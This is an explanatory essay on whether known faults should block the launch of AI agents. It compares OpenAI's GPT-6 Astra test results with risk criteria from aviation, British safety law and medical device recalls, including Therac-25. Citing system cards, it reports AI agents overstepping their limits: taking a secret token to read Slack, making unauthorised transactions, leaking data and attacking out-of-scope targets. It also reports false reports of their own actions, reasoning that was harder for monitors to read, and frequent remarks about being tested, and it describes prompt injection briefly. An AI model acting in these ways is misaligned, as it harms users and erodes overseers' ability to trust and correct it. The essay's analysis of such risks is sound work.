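# When known model weaknesses should block a product release

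## What does it mean to launch an AI agent with a known weakness?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending email, running code or buying things, as well as producing text. Developers test their agents before launch, publish many of the faults they find, and usually launch anyway. Occasionally, a developer cancels the launch instead. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of staying within authorised tasks and reporting its own actions.

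A known weakness is a fault or bad tendency that the developer has found and recorded before launch. Other industries also have to decide which weaknesses should stop a launch, and in some of them outside bodies decide. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). AI companies mostly set their own limits and apply them in different ways.

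### Model and product

The model at the core of an AI product is a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, and a product is an AI system that a company offers to users. To make an agent, the developer adds a harness, which Fast Company Middle East describes as the software layer that lets a model work like an agent.

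OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes one such product, which combines a model from the company's o3 family, a remote web browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside applications such as Google Drive. OpenAI added to the safeguards it already had from Operator, an earlier browsing agent, because the terminal and the larger number of users brought new risks.

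Safety depends more on the product than on the model. Suppose a model picks the wrong recipient for one email in a thousand. If the product drafts messages for a person to check and send, that person will catch most of the errors. If the same model has access to a hospital's patient records and can send emails without review, each error is a breach of privacy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an effect of this sort. OpenAI tested several models on office tasks in email, browsing and sales software, with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions that tells the agent when it must stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The table shows the share of bad outcomes for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

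| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, bare | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, bare | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI made the tasks deliberately tricky, so the rates don't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use, but comparing the models is still useful. A set of instructions prevented most of the older model's unauthorised transactions. The same instructions helped much less with Astra, whose data leaks did not fall at all. A safeguard's effectiveness depends on the model, so a developer has to test the two together.

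An agent's behavior also depends on what the user or operator writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the task description did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the description ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected the result. A test result therefore describes a particular configuration, and readers can easily miss which one. For example, the hacking results in OpenAI's *path to astra* come from a version with special access, not from the default product.

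### Risk, safeguards and the system card

An agent that pays a company's invoices might tend to pay fraudsters whose names resemble those of real suppliers. That tendency is the hazard, or possible source of harm. Severity is how bad the harm is, which here depends on how much money leaves the account and whether the bank can get it back. Likelihood is how often the agent makes the mistake, and exposure is how many invoices it handles, at how many companies. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Greater exposure raises that probability, because even a rare mistake will happen regularly if the agent handles enough invoices.

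OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the responses, or 0.063%, as serious. A serious flag means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At the same rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags. The rate among outside customers could be quite different, and OpenAI treats the number mainly as a signal about internal use.

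A safeguard is anything the developer adds to make harm less likely or less severe. For the invoice agent, it could be a payment limit or a requirement that a person approve every new supplier. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and a risk acceptance criterion is the rule for deciding whether that risk is low enough for the developer to go ahead. In the procedure that Ziosi and colleagues take from existing standards, the developer compares the risk with the criterion, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and then reassesses the risk.

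A blocking criterion is a test result or condition that stops a launch until someone resolves it. OpenAI introduced blocking evaluations for Astra before its own employees could use the model widely as a coding agent. So the company decides whether to launch a model internally before it decides whether to release it to the public, and outsiders know much less about how companies make the internal decision.

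When a developer launches a model, it reports the model's tests, safeguards and known weaknesses in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers topics including the model's biological and cybersecurity capabilities, its use inside the company, and the safeguards.

### Kinds of weakness

The simplest weakness is error, such as booking a flight for the wrong month or copying the wrong figure into a form. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which examines 283 reported cases of harm from failures of automated systems between 2012 and 2021, argues that error gets too little attention. In one example, New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme even though the pilot had a reported error rate of 100%. The paper also makes an argument that applies directly to launches, which is that weighing a product's benefits against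 its drawbacks only makes sense if the product works, because otherwise it has no benefits.

A scope violation is an action beyond what the user or operator authorised. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, the user had asked for an investigation of duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. An agent that violates scope may still do the job competently.

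False reporting is a misleading account of what the agent did. OpenAI tests for it by giving the model a task that would normally need a web search, disabling the search tool, and counting the answers that don't mention the tool wasn't working. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. False reporting is serious because the agent's report is often the only thing the user checks.

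Two further weaknesses can be exploited by people with bad intentions. In prompt injection, an outsider targets the user by placing text in a web page, email or file that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction, such as a command on a hotel's page to forward the user's emails. In misuse, the user asks for help with wrongdoing, such as fraud, and the model complies even though its developer trained it to refuse.

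Finally, an agent's behaviour can be hard to oversee. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that when Astra misbehaved, its reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain such signs. It also found that Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw such remarks even more often in its own tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence either way. This weakness does no harm by itself, but it lowers confidence in the measurements of all the others.

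One incident can combine several of these failures. For example, an injected instruction may lead an agent to make an unauthorised payment and then leave it out of its report. It is still useful to distinguish the failures because they need different remedies. Narrower permissions limit scope violations but don't prevent false reports.

### What is different about agents

An agent's mistake takes effect at once, whereas a person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it does harm. Some of an agent's mistakes are also permanent. OpenAI's examples of serious behaviour include deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user and uploading credentials or personal data to unapproved services. The owner may be able to restore deleted files from a backup, but can't erase a stranger's copy of personal data.

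Every copy of a model also has the same weakness, so from the day of launch, all copies of an agent will tend to fail in the same situations. Human clerks, by contrast, make different mistakes on different days, and their colleagues catch many of them.

An average failure rate is a reasonable summary of ordinary errors, but a poor one for a weakness that people deliberately try to trigger. If each attempt to get harmful help succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and a hundred attempts, that chance is 63%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true chance is probably higher. OpenAI applies the same principle in one of its misuse tests, where the model passes only if it resists all n attempts.

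A developer can change an AI agent overnight, which a car maker cannot do with every car on the road. OpenAI first published safety information on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for an updated version of both, followed on 7 October. Fast updates make it less dangerous to launch with a fault that the developer knows how to fix, but they also mean that the product in use may soon differ from the one the developer tested.

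Open weights, model files that anyone can download and run, are the exception. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, giving a reason for postponing such a model: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

### Why neither perfection nor disclosure is the test

A rule against launching any agent with a known weakness would block practically every agent. It would also reward developers who avoid looking for weaknesses, since they would be the least likely to know of any.

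OpenAI rightly says in the card that a zero in one test does not establish that Astra will respect every boundary elsewhere. The zero came from some very difficult security exercises in which OpenAI planted a tempting target out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. But in AISI's tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet.

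Blocking a new agent that fails 3% of the time may leave people using an old one that fails 8% of the time. That comparison is fair but limited, because one agent is rarely better on every measure. Astra did better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's behaviour tests, but it was harder for monitors to follow and far more capable of doing damage.

Disclosure is a weaker defence than it may seem, because publishing a hazard does not reduce it. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety standards rank protective measures by how well they work, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last. Disclosure does help customers make informed choices and lets outsiders check the developer's reasoning. OpenAI has extended it beyond launch day with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came with six reports of unexpected or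 concerning behaviour.

Disclosing a weakness in a system card informs people even less when the product is an agent. Someone who receives an agent's mistaken email has probably never seen a system card. A user who has read that the agent sometimes makes false reports still doesn't know which ones are false. The card can also be wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after launch because it had set up the test incorrectly.

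Two readers of the same card can reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra had become harder to monitor, but wrote that its tests of the model's behaviour made the company confident in releasing it. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, read the card as a worrying picture of dangerous hacking ability in a model that researchers cannot confidently control. They had largely the same facts but no agreed criterion for how much risk is too much.

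### The four decisions

A developer that knows of a weakness can launch, launch with restrictions, delay or cancel.

Launching an AI agent means releasing it to all its intended users, with whatever safeguards it has. The developer can restrict its users, capabilities or permissions. OpenAI restricted both users and capabilities when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, and that OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Fast Company Middle East reported that the model was off in business workspaces until an administrator turned it on.

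To delay is to still plan a release but hold it until a test, a repair or a safeguard is complete. OpenAI had done this with the same model a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A company can thus make more than one of the four decisions about the same model over time, and can make different decisions about different parts of it on launch day.

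Cancelling a release means deciding not to release that version at all, though the developer can still train a successor. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a cancellation from a long delay. Altman postponed the open-weight model without giving a new date, saying only that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. A delay is more meaningful when the developer also states which result would end it.

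## How do safety engineers decide that a remaining risk is acceptable?

A developer needs a risk acceptance criterion to say which test result would end a delay. Industries with a longer history of accidental deaths than AI companies have developed several such criteria, which sometimes conflict.

Suppose an email agent does 10 million tasks a day for a million users, and a known fault makes it destroy or leak data in 1 task in 100,000. That is about 100 incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. Most are a nuisance, and a few are much worse. The criteria applied to this agent are real, but the agent, its costs and its error rates are invented.

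### Fixed limits

The simplest criterion is a numerical limit on the risk. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sorts aircraft system failures by severity and sets a different maximum probability for each level.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
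| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one in 10 million for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, so each had a limit of one in a billion. An aircraft with a thousand ways to fail catastrophically could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the overall target tenfold.

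An AI developer who borrowed this scale would first have to choose a unit. Measured per task, the email agent's incident rate just meets the limit for a major failure but is a hundred times the limit for a hazardous one. The risk looks worse when measured per user, because someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day has a 3.6% chance of an incident within a year.

The FAA probably wouldn't use the number here. It reserves these probabilities for failures that behave statistically, but relies on a rigorous development process to address design errors in complex systems, where nobody can test every state. With narrow exceptions, it also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, be catastrophic. It does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. If one wrong action by the email agent could kill several people, this approach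 would block the launch whatever the estimated rate.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Britain, sets limits on each person's yearly risk of death. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. In between, it is tolerable, which means that people will live with it in return for some benefit as long as somebody is controlling it properly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports the same figures for the public in UK nuclear regulation, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but counted per plant-year.

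If one in 100,000 of the email agent's incidents leads to a death, there would be about one death every three years. The average yearly risk per user would be about 1 in 2.7 million, which is broadly acceptable. But HSE usually assesses risk for a hypothetical person in a particular relation to the hazard. That person might be a woman who has never used the product but is hiding from a violent former husband. Her lawyer's agent handles 1,000 emails about her in a year, with about a 1% chance of mishandling one of them. If one such error in fifty led to her death, her yearly risk would be 1 in 5,000, twice the limit for the public.

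HSE concedes that rules based on each person's right to protection can lead regulators to assume unrealistic worst cases, at large cost for little benefit. A bigger difficulty for the email agent is that these limits are for deaths, and there is no equivalent for lost files. HSE calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks and does not apply the nuclear limits unchanged to every other industry, so somebody still has to choose a limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

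The limit can also depend on whether the activity has already started. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the yearly risk of death there is above 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. It reasons that refusing permission costs little compared with making existing buildings safer. The same argument supports a stricter limit for a fault found before launch than for one found in a product people already depend on. The argument is weaker for software, because developers can often repair it cheaply.

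### Why an average can hide a disaster

Many organisations set their limits on a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The cell where a risk falls determines what the organisation must do about it. The email agent's fault is nearly certain to occur every day and is usually minor, so it might fall in a cell marked "reduce if practical". That rating would reflect the usual harm and leave out the more serious harm to the woman in hiding.

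A developer can also lower a risk's rating by splitting it into smaller hazards. If the fault, which occurs 100 times a day, is listed as twenty hazards, such as deleted calendars and misdirected invoices, each occurs five times a day and may drop into a milder category. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, a single limit of 100 in a million for all three has replaced them, which leaves less to gain from dividing the risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that numerical risk scores can compress the uncertainty behind them and look more precise than they are.

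Expected value, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, has a related problem because it can be the same for frequent small harms and a rare large one. If every incident exposes one person's data, the email agent exposes 36,500 people a year. A different fault that leaks a hospital group's entire archive of 365,000 patients about once a decade has the same expected value. Yet a company can apologise to and compensate 100 people a day, but may be unable to cope with 365,000 at once.

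A frequency-severity plot, or F/N diagram, distinguishes the two. It shows how often events harm at least N people, for each value of N. The everyday fault appears as a single high point at N = 1, while the archive fault is a low line extending to 365,000. Regulators can draw a limit across the diagram. HSE considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. That figure comes from a cluster of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable.

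Some regulators reduce the permitted frequency of an accident faster than its harm increases. Koessler and colleagues give the Dutch nuclear limit as 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. If a regulator accepted the email agent's 36,500 single-person leaks a year and applied the same ratio to larger leaks, it would allow a leak affecting 1,000 people about once in 27 years. A rule based on expected value would allow 36 such leaks a year.

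### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk limit gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further after meeting it. British law addresses this with a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the definition to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Under that definition, the owner must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

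Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, a company may have to adopt a precaution even if its costs exceed its benefits, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require. There is no formula for how much greater the costs can be, but the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes rules of thumb that some of its inspectors use: up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

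Suppose the average incident with the email agent does $200 of harm, or $7.3 million a year in total. The developer could hold every deletion and outgoing message for an hour so that users can cancel them. This would prevent 80% of the harm, worth $5.8 million, and cost $10 million a year in computing and lost convenience. The delay would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP still requires it, even with the lowest multiple, because the cost is only 1.7 times the benefit. The developer could also have a second model check every action, at half a cent per task. That would cost $18 million a year and remove most of the remaining $1.5 million of harm. The cost would be about 14 times the benefit, so the developer may decline. The agent would then launch with the delay and cause about 20 incidents a day.

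Usually nobody does this arithmetic. Inspectors compare the company's precautions with good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, and ask for a calculation only when the situation is complex or new. Email agents are new enough that a developer would probably have to argue from first principles, and it would be choosing the $200 figure itself.

Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues find the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard vague, and some blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. It can also be too lenient, because a terrible risk already meets the standard if every remedy is very expensive. That is why regulators combine it with an upper limit, above which the cost of a remedy does not justify leaving a risk in place.

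### Comparison with an existing system

European transport regulation uses the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", which requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. This criterion avoids putting a price on harm. Under it, whether the email agent's remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent replaces.

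| Comparison | Error rate | Incidents per day | Email agent (100 per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assistants doing all 10 million tasks | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | Passes |
| The developer's previous agent | 1 in 50,000 | 200 | Passes |
| The best rival agent | 1 in 200,000 | 50 | Fails |
| People doing 1 million tasks themselves and skipping the rest | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | Fails |

In the last row, the agent's error rate is a fifth of a person's, but the total number of incidents doubles because the agent is cheap and people give it work that nobody would have done before. The agent therefore passes a comparison of error rates but fails a comparison of total harm.

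Because risk standards apply to overall risk, they allow a system to be worse in one respect if it is at least as much better in another. An email agent that loses more data but falls for fewer frauds could pass, even if the people who lose data are not the people it saves from fraud.

### Weighing benefits against risks

Suppose each task saves a user three minutes, worth a dollar. The email agent then produces $10 million of benefit a day against $20,000 of harm. It passes by 500 to 1, with or without the one-hour delay. Postponing the launch for a month to repair the fault would cost users $300 million in lost time and prevent $600,000 of harm. By this criterion, the developer of a popular product should almost never postpone a launch to repair a fault.

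HSE objects to relying only on weighing risks against benefits, because a large enough benefit could then justify any risk to anyone. The benefit is also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues explain that shipping regulators estimated how much benefit should accompany each expected death by looking at aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out benefits such as scientific discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty. They mention an alternative from climate planning, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably in most of them.

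The more basic problem is that the people harmed may not be the people who benefit. Suppose 40 of the 100 daily incidents harm someone who isn't a user, such as a patient whose clinic's agent sends her test results to a stranger. Medical device regulators also weigh benefit against risk, but the patient who bears a device's risk usually stands to benefit from it too. The clinic's patient gets little or none of the $10 million. Koessler and colleagues also list consent as an acceptance criterion. By that criterion, the 60 incidents affecting users could be acceptable if the users understood the risk, but the other 40 could not. A developer concerned about this might launch the agent for sorting and drafting but hold back its ability to send messages, since sent messages cause most of the incidents that harm non-users.

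Public concern can also make a statistically low risk unacceptable. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run certain adventure activities, even though the past rate of deaths was low. HSE's explanation is that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations looking after the young.

### Risk thresholds for AI

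AI developers have mostly avoided stating how much harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues call such a statement a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might require that releasing a system not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Companies more often use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Ability is easier to test than risk, but it is only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

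They propose deriving the capability threshold from a limit on acceptable risk. The developer, or preferably a regulator, first sets that limit. The developer then models how an ability could lead to harm and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards attached to it have to bring the risk back down. Without this link, a company may accept far more risk from one ability than from another without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide that whatever the tests found is acceptable once the product is ready to release.

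Koessler and colleagues say that, for now, risk thresholds should inform launch decisions but not determine them. There are few past incidents to learn from, so risk estimates depend heavily on models and expert judgement, which are weakest for rare disasters. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to estimate low. One remedy they propose is to split a scenario, such as a biological attack, into steps and ask different assessors about each. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the launch.

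These doubts matter less for the email agent than for a biological attack, because a fault that occurs 100 times a day soon produces plenty of data, although measuring it before launch takes many test tasks. A capability threshold is nearly useless here, since the agent may have no dangerous ability and a more capable one might lose less data. For ordinary faults like this one, a direct limit on incidents, such as ten a day affecting people who aren't users, is more relevant and easier to check.

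Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 review finds that capability thresholds are still the usual criterion, but that companies apply them in different ways and often without a safety margin. A margin is needed because tests can miss problems and safeguards can fail. If the email agent's limit were 100 incidents a day, an estimate of exactly 100 should not pass. The review also finds little guidance on adding risks together. Concorde's regulators had a limit on total risk that they could divide among individual risks, but AI developers' frameworks seldom explain how to judge the combined risk of an agent with, for example, ten known faults, each just within its own limit.

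### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many AI companies now judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds over a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

The objection to judging a product against those already on the market is that the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose every developer may release an email agent up to 20% worse than the worst one on the market, on the grounds that this adds little risk. If the first agent causes 100 incidents a day, the next may cause 120 and the one after that 144. After ten such steps, an agent may cause about 620 incidents a day, even though every developer has followed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows without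 anyone detecting it. Requiring each agent to be no worse than the last would stop the error rate from rising, but total incidents could still rise with use. If use grew sixteenfold at the same error rate, 100 incidents a day would become 1,600.

The argument for using marginal risk is that it measures how much a decision changes the risk. Criminals broke into computers before AI existed, and blocking one model doesn't remove that risk. For such dangers, Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually refer to the increase that AI causes. They would state that increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. They accept that the right baseline is often unclear, and insist that whoever sets the threshold define it. They also warn against including the risk expected from competitors' future systems in the baseline,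 because each company could then justify being reckless by saying that the others will be.

That reply is sound for a single launch, but the objection is about many launches in a row. Fixing the baseline at a date, say before anyone sold email agents, would stop it from drifting. But a careful developer arriving late could then find that its rivals had already used up the acceptable increase in risk, and blocking its safer product would leave people with the worse ones. A limit on total risk therefore has to apply to the agents already on sale as well as to the next one, and no single developer can impose that on its competitors.

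## When may a medical device with known hazards be sold, and when is it recalled?

Medical device makers have to judge all of a product's remaining risks together. AI developers' frameworks seldom explain how to do this. Device makers follow an international standard, ISO 14971, that covers a device from its first design until the last unit goes out of use. The standard gives no figure for acceptable risk. Each manufacturer writes its own criteria, and regulators can reject the result.

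### From intended use to sale

An infusion pump delivers drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. The maker of a hypothetical pump would start by defining its intended use as trained nurses giving prescribed drugs to hospital patients. The maker would also list foreseeable misuse, such as leaving the pump unplugged for a whole shift.

The maker next does a hazard analysis, tracing how each hazard could lead to harm. For example, a pump's battery could run down and its alarm fail, so that the pump stops and a patient who needs the drug to keep up her blood pressure collapses. Suppose the pump stops without warning once in 200,000 infusions, and one such stop in 50 seriously injures someone. The risk of serious injury is the product of the two, or 1 in 10 million infusions. Keeping the two estimates separate is useful because different safeguards affect each one. A better battery makes stops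 rarer, while a second alarm makes a stop less likely to injure anyone.

If the risk exceeds the maker's criteria, the maker adds risk controls. It tries a safer design (a battery that outlasts any infusion) before a protective measure (an alarm with its own power supply) or an instruction (to keep the pump plugged in). The maker has to verify that each control works and creates no new hazard. For example, a pump alarm that sounds ten times an hour creates a hazard because nurses learn to ignore alarms.

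The maker then evaluates each residual risk. If one is still too high and no further control is practicable, the maker can weigh it against the medical benefit. Finally, the maker evaluates the overall residual risk, because risks that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. ISO 14971 requires this last step but lets the maker choose the method.

The maker must tell users about significant residual risks and must keep collecting complaints and service records after sale. If injuries are more common than it estimated, it revisits its risk analysis.

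European and American law differ on when a manufacturer may stop adding safeguards. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a device safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. Suppose a pump already does far more good than harm, and a $40 part would halve its risk. The pump meets the American standard without the part, but European law requires the manufacturer to add it unless doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

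The European duty is also stricter than Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, which explains the words "as far as possible" in earlier EU law, manufacturers may not take economic considerations into account when reducing risk, and they may not count warnings as risk reduction. Taken literally, the duty would never end, since engineers can nearly always make a device slightly safer, so in practice somebody still has to decide what counts as possible.

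### What a recall involves

A recall can leave a device with its users. FDA guidance for the public describes two forms of recall, correction and removal. In a correction, the company repairs, adjusts, inspects or relabels the device where it is. In a removal, the company takes the device elsewhere to do that work or to destroy it.

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is. In Class I, the product has a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death. In Class II, it may cause a temporary or reversible health problem, or has a slight chance of causing a serious one. In Class III, it is unlikely to cause any harm.

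A recall's class reflects how serious the hazard is, but it doesn't determine the remedy. The American company Becton, Dickinson (BD) had two recalls of its Alaris infusion pump in the most serious class. In one, described in FDA's *Correction Alert*, BD updated the instructions and left the pumps in use. In the other, described in FDA's *Update on Alert*, it removed certain devices.

The manufacturer usually starts the recall. The FDA can order one if the company refuses, but has rarely needed to. Companies must report to the FDA any correction or removal made to reduce a risk to health, and the rule in the Federal Register (1997) defines such a risk to match recall Classes I and II. However, the company makes the first judgement of how dangerous a fault is.

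### Therac-25

That first judgement can be badly wrong. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven Therac-25s, radiation therapy machines made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

Earlier models had hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevent the beam from firing when the machine is in the wrong position. AECL replaced many of them with software checks in the Therac-25. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, with no justification. The previous model, the Therac-20, had related software faults, but its interlocks prevented injuries.

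The first overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. AECL's engineers told him that the fault he suspected was impossible. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, a machine stopped and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed each time the machine stopped, as was standard. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

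AECL couldn't reproduce the Hamilton failure but suspected a faulty switch. It told four American users to check the position of a component by eye, without mentioning that anyone had been hurt, and the FDA rated this a Class II recall. AECL then modified the switch mechanism, claimed that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, and told users to resume normal operation. Canadian regulators asked for further changes that November, including an independent interlock. AECL didn't install one, and four more overdoses followed.

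The FDA declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective in May 1986, after two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but hospitals kept using it while its manufacturer, AECL, planned a correction. After another overdose in Yakima, Washington, the agency lost confidence that AECL could find all the software faults. On 10 February 1987 it asked AECL to tell customers to stop routine treatment until the company had added hardware interlocks, except for individual patients whose need for treatment outweighed the risk. The FDA rated the recall Class I in May, and the advice to stop routine use lasted until August.

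Leveson and Turner consider it a mistake to assume that fixing one error will prevent future accidents, because "there is always another software bug". They recommend designing the rest of the system so that a software failure isn't catastrophic. The two main hardware additions to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, did this. One verified the position of the turntable that shaped the beam, and the other shut off the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. Both would work even if the software had an error that nobody had found.

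### When a faulty device may stay in use

The exception for urgent treatment reflects the fact that removing any faulty device can also hurt patients. FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) explains how the agency weighs that harm against the harm of leaving the device in use. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't cover the decision to clear a new device.

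| Subject | Factors |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Its type, size, likelihood and duration; how much patients value it; benefit to staff and carers; medical necessity, including whether a substitute is available |
| Risk | Severity; likelihood, including how many faulty devices are on the market and for how long patients are exposed; false test results; patients' tolerance of the risk; risk to staff and carers |
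| The decision | Uncertainty; possible mitigations; whether the maker or user can detect the fault; how the device fails; whether similar devices share the problem; the effect on patients of removing it; whether patients and carers want to keep it; the nature of the violation; the company's record |

The FDA illustrates the factors with hypothetical or simplified cases. In one, a coated implant stays on the market despite a malfunction that has caused blood loss in three of about 3,000 operations, none with serious injury. The implant reduces blood clots by more than 80%, no comparable treatment exists, and withdrawing the implant would cancel hundreds of operations. Surgeons can deal with the malfunction when it happens, and most patients in a representative sample still wanted the device. The manufacturer warns surgeons and monitors the problem.

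In another case, some batches of a home pregnancy test give too many false positives. A false positive is less frightening than blood loss during surgery, but the manufacturer still withdraws those batches, because pharmacies sell plenty of tests that work and a woman using a faulty one is unlikely to realise that it is wrong.

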